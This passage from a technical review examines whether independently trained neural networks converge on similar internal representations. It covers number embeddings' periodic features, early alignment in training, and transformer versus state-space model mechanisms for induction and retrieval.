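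Even when networks had similar geometry, new knowledge did not always fit into it. Park fine-tuned a network trained on all seven tasks to add 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. When the fine-tuning data included distances, a probe for the new cities' coordinates made errors almost ten times as large as when the data came only from other tasks. The network could use the new cities in some questions but had not placed them properly on its internal map. All of these networks were transformers, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on a variety of tasks would also make different architectures converge.

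### Fewer solutions but less agreement

Umar and Laio studied a case in which a task can have a single solution and separately trained networks still disagree. They started with a linear network that has one hidden layer and learns to predict a number from $d$ inputs. The number is a weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. Two identical networks each train on their own $n$ examples, with the same true weights but separate noise. If $\alpha=n/d$ and $S$ is the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise, the correlation between the trained hidden representations is

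$$\rho=\frac{S}{S+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}\ \ (\alpha>1),\qquad \rho=\frac{\alpha S}{S+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\ \ (\alpha<1)$$

The formula gives these values:

| Examples per input ($\alpha$) | Signal equal to noise | Signal five times the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

A cleaner signal always makes the networks more alike, but more data can make them less alike at first. With fewer examples than inputs, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. When the numbers are equal, exactly one set of overall weights does, and it has to fit the noise as well as the signal. The networks have the least freedom at this point but agree the least, because each has fitted its own noise, and tight constraints make networks alike only if the constraints are shared.

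The same dip appeared in simulations with ReLU networks, though it no longer reached zero. It also appeared in convolutional networks trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10. Umar and Laio measured agreement between these networks by how well an input's nearest neighbour in one network predicts its neighbours in the other. Replacing some of the labels with random ones lowered this agreement.

Closer alignment also did not always mean better accuracy. With plenty of data, linear networks trained on stronger signals agreed more closely but had the same error on new examples. With very little data, a stronger signal increased both agreement and error. The larger error partly reflects how error was measured, because a network that has learned almost nothing misses nearly the whole signal, so its error grows with the signal's strength. The result with plenty of data is better evidence that performance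 alone cannot determine agreement, since it shows that networks with similar performance can differ considerably in how closely they agree internally.

### How early alignment appears

If task difficulty causes convergence, networks should become more alike as they get better at the task. Every network with a loss below 0.5 also has a loss below 1, so lowering the loss limit $\varepsilon$ can exclude networks but cannot add any. The number of units a network must use to meet that limit, $m(\varepsilon)$, can therefore only rise or stay the same as $\varepsilon$ falls.

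Kapoor and colleagues instead found that alignment develops early in training. They trained pairs of convolutional networks on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, two collections of labelled pictures. After each pass through the data, they rotated one network's representations to match the other's as closely as possible (the Procrustes method). Nearly all the alignment was present after the first pass, well before accuracy levelled off. A network at that stage was also well aligned with another that had finished training. Vision transformers and networks that learned without labels showed the same early plateau. In Pythia language models, alignment peaked after 8 to 10 billion tokens and then held steady or fell slightly, although prediction continued to improve up to 300 billion. Similarly, the arrangement of the cities in Park's networks was essentially fixed in the first 15 percent of training, while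 the loss continued to fall.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that shared input statistics and architectural biases drive convergence, and they present this as a challenge to contravariance. The pattern across layers supports their conclusion. Zippering would carry alignment from the output back towards the input, and errors can grow at every step, so alignment should tend to weaken towards the input. In the convolutional networks, however, alignment was strongest in the earliest layers and weakest near the output. The first layers were similar even before training, and training sometimes made them slightly less so.

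The timing does not rule out the task as a cause. One pass through ImageNet covers more than a million images, and the task loss shapes the weights from the first one. Kapoor and colleagues did not measure when in that pass the alignment arose, and they acknowledge that their measures may miss later changes. The only measure they tracked over the course of training was the fit after a rotation, so agreement between individual units, which the weak–strong theorem is about, could have kept growing.

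The results are also consistent with the theorems, which give only a minimum level of alignment. Networks can exceed that minimum early in training for other reasons. But if they are already alike while many worse and presumably more varied solutions are still open to them, a shortage of good solutions did not make them alike. Early alignment is therefore evidence against the last part of the improvement being the cause, though the first and easiest part of the task might still matter. Yamins and Nayebi cite one study that supports the difficulty explanation, in which recurrent networks from different random starts developed more similar dynamics on harder tasks, even as their weights became more different. An experiment could separate the effect of difficulty from that of input statistics by giving two groups of networks the same pictures in the same order, with easy labels for one group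 ("animal or vehicle") and harder labels for the other (a hundred animal species and vehicle models). If input statistics are responsible, alignment within each group should reach the same level at the same early stage.

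## Number representations as a controlled test of convergence

Researchers have to change one thing at a time to separate the effect of a task from the effect of its inputs. Fu and colleagues did this for how language models represent whole numbers. Numbers are convenient because their properties, such as being even or ending in 7, are exact, so researchers know in advance what to look for.

### Periodic number features

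The Llama 3 tokenizer gives every whole number from 0 to 999 its own token, and each of these tokens has a learned vector $e(n)$, the token embedding. Parts of this vector rise and fall regularly as $n$ increases. A feature with period 10 has the same value for 7, 17 and 27, and a feature with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones. The discrete Fourier transform measures how strong each of these waves is:

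$$\text{power}=\frac1N\left(\Big\lVert\sum_n e(n)\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T}\Big\rVert^2+\Big\lVert\sum_n e(n)\sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\Big\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of embeddings and $T$ is the period, so the wave has a frequency of $1/T$. A spike is a frequency with much more power than its neighbours.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that the number embeddings of GPT-2-XL contain strong waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and that the model uses such waves to add. To answer 15 + 93, it combines long-period waves that favour numbers near 108 with short-period waves that favour numbers ending in 8. Filtering out the waves with periods of about ten or less in all layers cut the model's accuracy from 99.7 to 27.1 percent. When they filtered only the attention layers, wrong answers were off by less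 than 6, so the model still got the rough size of the sum right but not its last digit.

Fu and colleagues then found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in a much wider range of systems: transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, state-space and other recurrent models such as Falcon-Mamba and xLSTM, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word a single fixed vector. The same spikes appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, probably because people like to write round numbers. A network could therefore acquire the spikes just by learning which numbers are common.

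### Why a spike does not make the last digit readable

Sorting the numbers by last digit gives ten classes, or $T$ classes for remainders after division by $T$. Let $\mu_r$ be the average embedding of class $C_r$ and $\mu$ the average of all the embeddings. The between-class scatter $S_B$ describes how far apart the class averages are, and the within-class scatter $S_W$ describes how widely the members of each class spread around their own average:

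$$S_B=\frac1T\sum_{r}(\mu_r-\mu)(\mu_r-\mu)^{\top},\qquad S_W=\frac1N\sum_{r}\sum_{n\in C_r}(e(n)-\mu_r)(e(n)-\mu_r)^{\top}$$

Fu and colleagues proved that the total power at period $T$ and its harmonics (periods $T/2$, $T/3$ and so on) is exactly $N$ times the total between-class scatter. The within-class scatter does not affect this power.

Their proof that this matters uses embeddings with a single entry. Write each number as $n=10m+r$, where $r$ is the last digit and $m$ is the rest, so that 347 has $r=7$ and $m=34$. Then set

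$$e(n)=Ar+Bm$$

With $A=1$ and the numbers from 0 to 999, two choices of $B$ give very different results:

| | $B=0.001$ | $B=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of 347 | 7.034 | 41 |
| Between-class scatter | 8.25 | 8.25 |
| Within-class scatter | 0.0008 | 833 |
| Power at period 10 and its harmonics | 8,250 | 8,250 |
| Best accuracy of a linear probe for the last digit | 100% | 10.9% |

When $B$ is 0.001, every number that ends in 7 has an embedding between 7 and 7.1, and nine cut-off points separate the ten last digits perfectly. When $B$ is 1, ten numbers with ten different last digits, including 347, 410, 401 and 392, all have the embedding 41, so the embedding gives almost no information about the last digit. Yet the spike at period 10 is equally high in both cases, at least a hundred times the power at neighbouring frequencies.

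The example works because both terms lie on the same line. If $m$ moved the embedding in a different direction from $r$, a probe could ignore that direction. Real embeddings have many directions, and Fu and colleagues therefore look for the one in which the classes separate best:

$$\max_{v}\ \frac{v^{\top}S_B\,v}{v^{\top}S_W\,v}$$

They call similar spikes "spectral convergence" and remainders that a linear probe can read "geometric convergence". The second name is slightly misleading, because a linear probe tests whether information can be decoded, not what the global geometry is.

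### Architecture and optimiser

For the main comparison, Fu and colleagues trained models with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text, with the Llama 3 tokenizer. They then trained linear probes on some of the number embeddings and tested them on the rest. The score is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 percent for perfect classification:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/T}{1-1/T}$$

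For the last digit, a score of 85 means that the probe is right about 87 percent of the time. The models trained with either AdamW, a standard optimiser, or the newer Muon:

| Architecture | $\kappa$ at period 10, AdamW | $\kappa$ at period 10, Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 72.1 | 85.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 69.7 | 77.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 80.1 | 76.7 |

Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recurrent, and their updates are linear in the state. They handle the past very differently from the transformer, but all three architectures made the last digit readable. The choice of optimiser had little effect on the spikes but changed the transformer's score by 13 points, more than the gap between architectures under Muon. Mamba-2 scored 3 points higher with AdamW, but that difference might not recur in another training run.

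The LSTM was the exception. Its power at period 10 was greater than the transformer's, but its best ratio of between-class to within-class scatter was about a hundred times smaller, and the probe did no better than guessing. Cutting the network from 12 layers to 4 made no difference. The LSTM's spectrum looked much like that of the raw counts, so its embeddings may have reflected little more than how common each number is.

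Recurrence can't explain the LSTM's lower scores, given the results for Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, and small LSTMs can learn belief states about as well as transformers do. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections to the 12-layer LSTM, its score rose to 39 for the last digit and to 85 for odd and even. Residual connections, which engineers can add to almost any architecture, therefore accounted for a large part of the difference. The remaining gap is harder to interpret because the original LSTM had only 101 million parameters, excluding embeddings, compared with about 185 million or more in the other models, and it lacked their normalisation layers.

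### Larger pretrained models

The same probe read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly, with every score above 98, in eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, two of them state-space models. In some of the larger models, it could also read the remainder after division by 3, which the last digit doesn't determine. Llama-3-8B scored 99.8 on this and Mamba-2.8B scored 99.4, while GPT-2 was at chance and Falcon-Mamba-7B reached only 48.5. On this property, a transformer and a state-space model are more alike than either is to another model of its own kind, but the models also differ in training data and size, so the comparison doesn't show why.

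Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, used representational similarity analysis to directly compare the geometry of token embeddings in eight models, all transformers, from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. Every pair of models agreed more closely on numbers than on a random sample of word pieces. The models also had the same 63 strongest frequencies. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose 63 as the largest cut-off at which agreement was perfect, and because even raw counts share the main spikes.

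They left out models above 30 billion parameters for lack of hardware, which excluded a known exception, OLMo 2 32B. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) had earlier found, in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, that this model's number embeddings bear little resemblance to the usual wave pattern. Yet it got only 0.05 percent of additions wrong, fewer than the smaller OLMo 2 models that do have the pattern. Its later layers might still build periodic features, but a model evidently doesn't need them in its token embeddings to add well.

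### Changing the training text

Fu and colleagues also kept the transformer and Muon fixed while changing what the model could learn from the text. Some changes limited how much preceding text the model could use. Others blocked attention between numbers, or moved numbers from one document into another, so that "bake at 350 degrees for 45 minutes" might become "bake at 12 degrees for 6 minutes". The most drastic change replaced every number with a random one while keeping each number as common as before.

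| Change | $\kappa$ at period 10 |
|---|---|
| None (windows of 1,024 tokens) | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers can interact | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| No numbers can interact | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between documents | 28.8 |
| Numbers replaced at random | about 0 |

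The spikes survived every change, as expected if they come from the counts. Whether the last digit was readable depended on which words and numbers occur together. Links between numbers and the surrounding words mattered most. A model that could use only those links scored 45.0, while one that had realistic sequences of numbers in the wrong documents scored 28.8.

With a window of two tokens, the model predicts the second token from the first and has no later prediction to store information for. Multi-step prediction, in any of the three senses distinguished at the start, therefore can't explain its score of 40.6. Word2vec, which learns word vectors from nearby words without modelling their sequence, reached 29.3 on the same text. Multi-step prediction may contribute to the rise from 40.6 to 85.4 with longer windows, but many more words and numbers also appear together in longer windows,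 and this experiment can't separate the two effects.

The readable structure may also help a model learn arithmetic. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the original model and the one trained on random numbers to add six- and nine-digit numbers, and the original learned much faster. However, the other model's training data had no numbers in a meaningful context, so it may also have lacked other useful knowledge.

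### Addition as a test of the multi-step condition

In another set of experiments, Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on nothing but sums, with two random seeds for each optimiser. This removes the statistics of ordinary text and lets the task itself vary. In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits and the tokenizer cut them into groups of three. To add 617,482 and 205,931, the model has to produce two tokens:

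- 482 + 931 = 1,413, so the last token is 413, with 1 to carry;
- 617 + 205 + 1 = 823, so the first token is 823.

In general, if $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the tokens in position $i$ and $\gamma_i$ is the carry (0 or 1), the answer in that position is

$$c_i=(a_i+b_i+\gamma_i)\bmod 1000$$

All the runs developed the same spikes, and probes could recover remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly, regardless of the optimiser.

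In the other version, both numbers and their sum were below 1,000, so each was a single token. The results depended on the optimiser and the seed. Muon produced spikes at frequencies unrelated to 2, 5 or 10. With AdamW, one run eventually learned to add new pairs of numbers and the other never did. Probe scores stayed near chance throughout. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues had trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on single-token sums, and it reached 94.4 percent accuracy without any periodic features.

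The two versions differ in more than the number of output tokens, so this is weaker evidence for the multi-step claim than it first appears. There are only about 500,000 single-token sums, and the model saw each about a thousand times, which encourages memorising. A fairer comparison used six-digit addition in both conditions and changed only the tokenizer. The model again developed the periodic structure when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when each number was one token. Even here, the model sees far fewer examples of each token when almost every six-digit number has its own.

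Fu and colleagues attribute the result to the sum wrapping around at 1,000, not to the number of steps as such. The models use the same vectors to read number tokens and to score them as answers, so a task with wraparound pushes the embeddings towards periodic structure. When all sums stay below 1,000, nothing wraps around, and the training data would be identical if the rule were addition modulo 1,111. The networks that learn clocks or pizzas support this explanation, since they develop periodic features on modular addition, which has a single-token answer, so several output tokens are not necessary.

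They do not seem to be sufficient either. Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in three number bases:

| Base | Remainders that a probe could read |
|---|---|
| 10 | After division by 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | After division by 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | None |

The results for bases 10 and 15 are strong evidence that the task selects the periods, because the pattern changed with the base as one would predict. Base 16 involves the same number of steps, but the model's spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance.

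Fu and colleagues attribute the failure to the factors of 16. By the Chinese remainder theorem, adding last digits in base 10 splits into two smaller problems, one modulo 2 and one modulo 5, and base 15 likewise splits into 3 and 5. Base 16 has no such split because $16=2^4$. This is a reasonable guess, but it is incomplete. In base 16, whether the last digit of a sum is even still depends only on whether the two last digits are odd or even, so the remainder modulo 2 should be useful there too. And 59, the modulus in the clock and pizza experiments, is prime and can't be split at all. Bases 9 and 12 would test the idea, since it predicts failure for $9=3^2$ and success for $12=3\times4$.

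The account of this experiment also gives spectra and probe scores for base 16 but not the accuracy of the sums. If the model never learned to add, its failure shows that training on a multi-step task is not enough, but does not show that succeeding at such a task would be enough. All the addition experiments used only transformers, so they test whether a task leads to the same structure across seeds and optimisers, not across architectures.

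### Months, years and places

Numbers are not the only words with an orderly arrangement. Language models tend to place the months on a circle, and a linear probe can read latitude and longitude from their representations of places. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive these shapes from the way words occur together. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other and $P_i$ the overall frequency of word $i$. Methods such as word2vec choose vectors whose dot products approximate

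$$M_{ij}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

which is positive when two words occur together more often than chance would predict.

The central assumption is a symmetry: $M_{ij}$ depends only on how far apart the two words are in time or space. January and March should then be related in the same way as June and August. Suppose, for example, that $M$ is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. Apart from rotations and reflections, only one arrangement of four vectors has these dot products. All four share a constant entry of 0.67, and the other entries are:

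| Season | First two entries | Third entry |
|---|---|---|
| Winter | (0.71, 0) | 0.22 |
| Spring | (0, 0.71) | −0.22 |
| Summer | (−0.71, 0) | 0.22 |
| Autumn | (0, −0.71) | −0.22 |

The first two entries put the seasons in order around a circle, and the third adds a small zigzag. In general, the symmetry produces pairs of sine and cosine waves. In the patterns Karkada and colleagues found in real text, the slowest waves are the strongest, so a plot of the two main directions shows a circle for the months. Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve with ripples. For US states, the main directions vary slowly across the map, so a linear probe can recover their coordinates.

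These predictions matched word vectors the researchers computed from Wikipedia and the representations inside Gemma 2 2B, a transformer, although the comparison with Gemma was mostly visual. The curve for years had kinks at the two world wars, where the large number of articles about particular years disturbs the symmetry. The circle of months remained when Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of one month with another. Words like "ski" and "beach" are also associated with particular times of year, and the months' co-occurrences with ten such words were enough to put the months in order.

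Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, generalise the theory to other symmetries and derive the sphere on which language models arrange celestial objects. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) shows that the attention between words, averaged over a body of text, correlates strongly with how often they occur together, which gives a reason to expect a theory of word vectors to apply to transformers.

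### When the data already contain the pattern

Raw counts from the training data fully account for the number spikes. The spikes could still pass the usual tests for convergence, because they recur in independently trained models of many architectures and an untrained network with random embeddings would not have them. A claim that networks share a learned structure therefore also needs to be compared with what the simplest statistics of the training data would give. For the readable last digit, which raw counts do not explain at all, word2vec's score of 29.3 is a better baseline, and the transformer and both linear recurrent models score far above it.

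A pattern that comes from the data can still produce real convergence, and Karkada and colleagues have explained why very different learners should end up with the same circle. There is less support for the claim that multi-step prediction causes the convergence. When Fu and colleagues randomised the numbers but kept the architecture, optimiser and next-token objective the same, the score for the last digit fell from 85.4 to about zero. The circle of months also appears in word vectors computed from pair counts alone, without multi-step prediction.

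Co-occurrence explains much less about what networks do with these representations. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months as a circle and could move six places around it. The evidence is that copying part of the model's activations from "6+8=" into a question about months made it answer "February", and copying activations from the question about August into an ordinary sum made it answer 14 (or sometimes 114).

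The same 28 neurons in one layer do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They use waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than 12 for months or 7 for weekdays. The circular representation of the answer becomes visible only several layers later. The model often goes wrong when converting the sum into the final answer. In about 63 percent of the cases where it gave the wrong month for questions like "twenty months after October", it had computed the right sum (30 in this example).

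## Transformers and state-space models compared from the inside

Numbers are a small part of what a language model learns, and word statistics strongly shape how it represents them. For a broader comparison, researchers can examine the activations of two trained models on ordinary text that both predict about equally well. The Pythia transformers and the first Mamba models suit this because they come in similar sizes, use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same text collection, the Pile. Differences between them therefore probably come from architecture, but similarities are harder to explain because the two families also share the next-token objective and residual connections.

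### One dominant direction or many

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz ran about 500,000 tokens of educational web text through five models. Two were transformers (Pythia-1.4B and Falcon-7B), two were state-space models (Mamba-1.4B and FalconMamba-7B), and Jamba2-3B was a hybrid containing both attention and Mamba layers. At each layer they measured how much of the variance lay along the single strongest direction, and how many dimensions the activations effectively used. If $\sigma_i$ measures how far the activations extend along direction $i$, the effective number of dimensions is

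$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\right),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

Four directions of equal extent give a value of 4. If one direction has 97 percent of the total extent and the other three have 1 percent each, the value is about 1.2.

In the transformers, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, one direction accounted for a disproportionate share of the variance. The state-space models spread their variance much more evenly, and they used more dimensions than transformers of the same size in all but the final layers.

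In Jamba2, the strongest direction becomes more dominant and the effective number of dimensions falls after each attention layer. The Mamba layers that follow gradually reverse both changes. All these layers were trained together on the same text, so neither the data nor the size of the model can explain the difference between them. This is good evidence that attention causes one direction to dominate.

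The lopsided shape made little difference to how much the activations could be compressed. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained small networks to compress each activation vector through a bottleneck of 64 to 512 numbers and then reconstruct it. They put one token's reconstructed vector back into the model and measured how much the output probabilities changed. Apart from Mamba's last layer, which was much more sensitive, this change varied similarly across the layers of Pythia and Mamba, with a correlation between 0.85 and 0.91. Similarity was lower on a stricter measure that also penalises differences in the size of the change, at 0.64 for the tightest bottleneck and 0.83 for the loosest.

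Linear probes gave a similar result on Wikipedia sentences expressing facts such as a person's occupation or the continent a place belongs to. A probe limited to a few directions did about equally well on both architectures, and removing the strongest directions hurt performance on both by similar amounts. The transformers' dominant direction evidently contained no special store of facts. The test was easy, though, because the probe read the activations at the last token of the word it had to identify, such as "Europe".

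### Matching neighbourhoods

The two architectures also place many of the same tokens close together. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compared the ten nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 tokens and found high overlap between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle layers of both models. The Falcon pair showed the same pattern. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz describe the measure as unaffected by any linear transformation of the whole space, but a linear transformation that stretches the space unequally can change which neighbours are nearest. The overlap is therefore more informative than their description implies, because the difference in global shape could have eliminated it.

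A few extreme tokens might explain why the global shapes differ so much while the neighbourhoods match. In the earlier six-word example, moving the van far away changed CKA drastically but left every nearest neighbour the same. Cárdenas Piepereit found a real case in two transformers, Qwen2 and Phi-3. The activation at the first token was so large that including it in the average made almost any two words appear identical. Repeating the variance measurements without the first token of each text would test whether that token also creates the dominant direction in Pythia and Falcon.

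Ben-Artzy and Schwartz report a second, less secure kind of local agreement. CKA between Pythia and Mamba averaged 0.52 on general text but 0.78 on sentences about a single relation, such as occupation. The gap remained after they rescaled the activations to give every direction equal variance over general text. But the general sample had about 10,000 tokens, while each relation had far fewer sentences, and chance CKA rises as the number of inputs falls. For vectors of 2,048 entries, the rough formula $d/(n+d)$ gives a chance score of 0.17 with 10,000 inputs and 0.67 with 1,000. Rescaling makes this problem worse because it makes the activations more like the random vectors the formula describes. The higher score for single relations can't count as evidence of shared geometry until it passes the permutation test.

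Pythia's neighbourhoods matched those of the finished Mamba model after 5,000 training steps, about 4 percent of the total, while Pythia's global shape took until about 25 percent to settle. Five thousand steps is roughly 10 billion tokens, close to when Kapoor and colleagues found that alignment between Pythia models peaked. Mamba's intermediate versions were not available, so nobody knows whether its neighbourhoods formed equally early. Even so, most of Pythia's improvement in prediction cannot have been necessary for the match.

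### Features found by sparse autoencoders

Comparing axes is difficult when single units respond to several unrelated things. A network can represent more properties than it has units by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It is a small network, trained separately on the activations $x$ of one layer, that computes

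$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,f$$

The vector $f$ has many more entries than $x$. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ and penalises large entries in $f$, so only a few entries are active at a time. Each entry is a feature, which ideally corresponds to one recognisable property, such as "the text is giving a date".

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, trained autoencoders with 24,576 features on every layer of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. They recorded when each feature was active over a million tokens and found, for each Pythia feature, the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly. To judge the result, they repeated the search with two closer relatives of the original Pythia model:

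| Compared with Pythia-160M | Mean correlation of the best match |
|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 0.74 |
| Pythia-160M trained from another random seed | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia-160M with retrained autoencoders | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture reduced the match between features only slightly more than changing the seed did, and much of the remaining mismatch came from the autoencoders themselves. More than 30 percent of Pythia's features matched a Mamba feature with a score above 0.95, whereas individual neurons hardly matched at all. Matching features also tended to lie at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 usually matched one near layer 12 of Mamba's 24.

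The best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, a prefix or a punctuation mark. More abstract features typically scored between 0.3 and 0.8. The simplicity of the best matches weakens the result somewhat, because two models with the same tokenizer receive the same tokens, and even an untrained network gives each token a different embedding. Wang and colleagues did not use untrained networks as a baseline. For each feature, the search also chose the best match from almost 600,000 Mamba features, which raises every score. Neither problem affects the comparison between 0.74 and 0.76 much, since both figures come from a similar search with the same tokenizer.

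A later study, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj et al., 2026), reports far stronger agreement, but its evidence is much weaker. It found that 99.98 percent of Mamba-130M's features were "aligned" with a feature of Pythia-70M. The alignment score is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. Nagaraj and colleagues counted any score above 0.35 as aligned, a threshold they chose after seeing the scores, and no pair scored higher than 0.41. Two features that were each active on 100 tokens would reach 0.41 by sharing only 58 of them. Two unrelated features could score 0.35 by chance if each were active on 52 percent of all tokens. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they have no baseline from random pairs, so the 99.98 percent figure means little.

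### Two steps to find an earlier item

Suppose a text mentions "Marta Kowalski" and later "Marta" again. A good model will now expect "Kowalski". Transformers usually manage this with a mechanism called induction, which takes two steps:

1. At "Kowalski", an attention head in one layer adds the information that the previous token was "Marta".
2. At the second "Marta", a head in a later layer finds the position that followed the first "Marta" and copies "Kowalski" from it.

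Mamba has no attention heads, but each of its layers begins with a short convolution that mixes every token with the three before it. Wang and colleagues traced induction in Mamba-130M by replacing activations one at a time and observing how the prediction changed. Most of the induction took place in layer 17. Its convolution combined the two names and wrote them into the recurrent state, which the layer read when the first name came up again. Both architectures therefore link the two names and then use the link to retrieve the second. Oddly, unlike the transformer, Mamba writes the link one token late, at the word after "Kowalski", and Wang and colleagues do not know why.

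Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, compared more architectures on an artificial version of the task. The model reads pairs of keys and values followed by one of the keys, and has to give its value. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" the answer is 3. Real sequences had 32 pairs, and only the answer counted towards the loss. The researchers replaced the relevant key in the list with another token, which made the question unanswerable. They then restored the original activation at one position between the first and second layers. The right answer could return only if the missing information had reached that position by then. The table gives the probability of the right answer, in percent, for the largest models:

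| Architecture | Intact | Key replaced | Restored at the key | Restored at its value | Restored at the final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

In the transformer and in Based, which alternates short convolutions with a simplified form of attention, the first layer linked the key to its value and the second retrieved the value. In Mamba and the recurrent model DeltaNet, the information had already reached the final token, so one layer had performed both steps.

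This difference looks smaller inside Mamba's layer. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had at least partly learned the task, the convolution carried the key to the token just after the value, with the same delay Wang and colleagues saw. Arora and colleagues also count this as induction, although different parts perform it in a different place. Without the convolution, Mamba could not learn the task at all.

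The outcome changed when keys and values no longer had to be next to each other, as in "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", where the answer is "John". On an artificial task like this, Mamba learned to answer correctly even without its convolution, and it now used two layers, as the transformer did. Conversely, earlier work cited by Arora and colleagues found that a single attention layer can learn induction if it has a convolution over two tokens. The number of layers involved therefore depends on the convolution, which engineers can add to either architecture, much as residual connections affected the LSTM's number embeddings.

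### Retrieval in large pretrained models

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, looked for retrieval mechanisms in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam answered by letter, so the model has to connect the right option with its label. In Llama-3.1-8B, a "gather" head collects each option into the last token of its line. An "aggregate" head in the next layer then compares these tokens and picks out the right one. In a version of the model pruned to the parts needed for MMLU, disabling either head cut accuracy from 66 percent to about 25 percent, the level of guessing.

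Researchers found the same two stages, gather and aggregate, in two state-space models, Falcon-Mamba-7B and Llamba-8B. Accuracy did not fall when they restricted gather heads to combining tokens within an option and aggregate heads to reading only the last token of each option. Only Falcon-Mamba is an independent case. Llamba is weak evidence of convergence because its developers distilled it from Llama, and its retrieval heads appeared in the same layers as Llama's.

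The state-space versions were less precise. Their heads also picked up neighbouring tokens, and they needed more heads for the same task. One aggregate head was enough for the pruned Llama to keep 98 percent of its MMLU score, whereas Falcon-Mamba needed four to keep 86 percent. Disabling 20 retrieval heads in the full models lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 44 percent and Llamba's by only 3 percent, because Llamba's other heads could do much of what the disabled heads did.

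Bick and colleagues found a shared mechanism, whereas Arora and colleagues found different mechanisms in small models. Bick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier study's shallow networks and synthetic tasks. The two studies also describe mechanisms at different levels of detail, as do the accounts of modular addition. Both architectures first link or collect items and then retrieve from the result, but they differ in which parts do this and how sharply those parts work.

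In hybrid models, the second stage, aggregation, develops mainly in the attention layers. Zamba2-7B has six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. When Bick and colleagues disabled aggregation in nine of its attention heads, its MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3 to 34.9 percent, while its score on tests of general knowledge stayed at about 70 percent. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) kept only 2 percent of a transformer's attention heads and converted the rest into recurrent ones. The resulting hybrid recovered over 95 percent of the original's performance on tasks that depend heavily on retrieval. Attention has other advantages. *Retrievit* (Pantazopoulos and Nikandrou, 2026) found that hybrids equalled or beat transformers at copying the tokens that followed a given phrase, but transformers remained better at reporting where in the sequence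 an item had appeared.

### What Mamba stores

Residual-stream comparisons leave out the recurrent state, where Mamba keeps its information about the past. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) examined that state in two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their prompt names a person, lists a phonebook, and then asks for that person's number. Since the name comes first, the model needs to keep only one ten-digit number, which should easily fit in its state. Mamba-2 still failed more often as the phonebook grew. Adding the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phonebooks.

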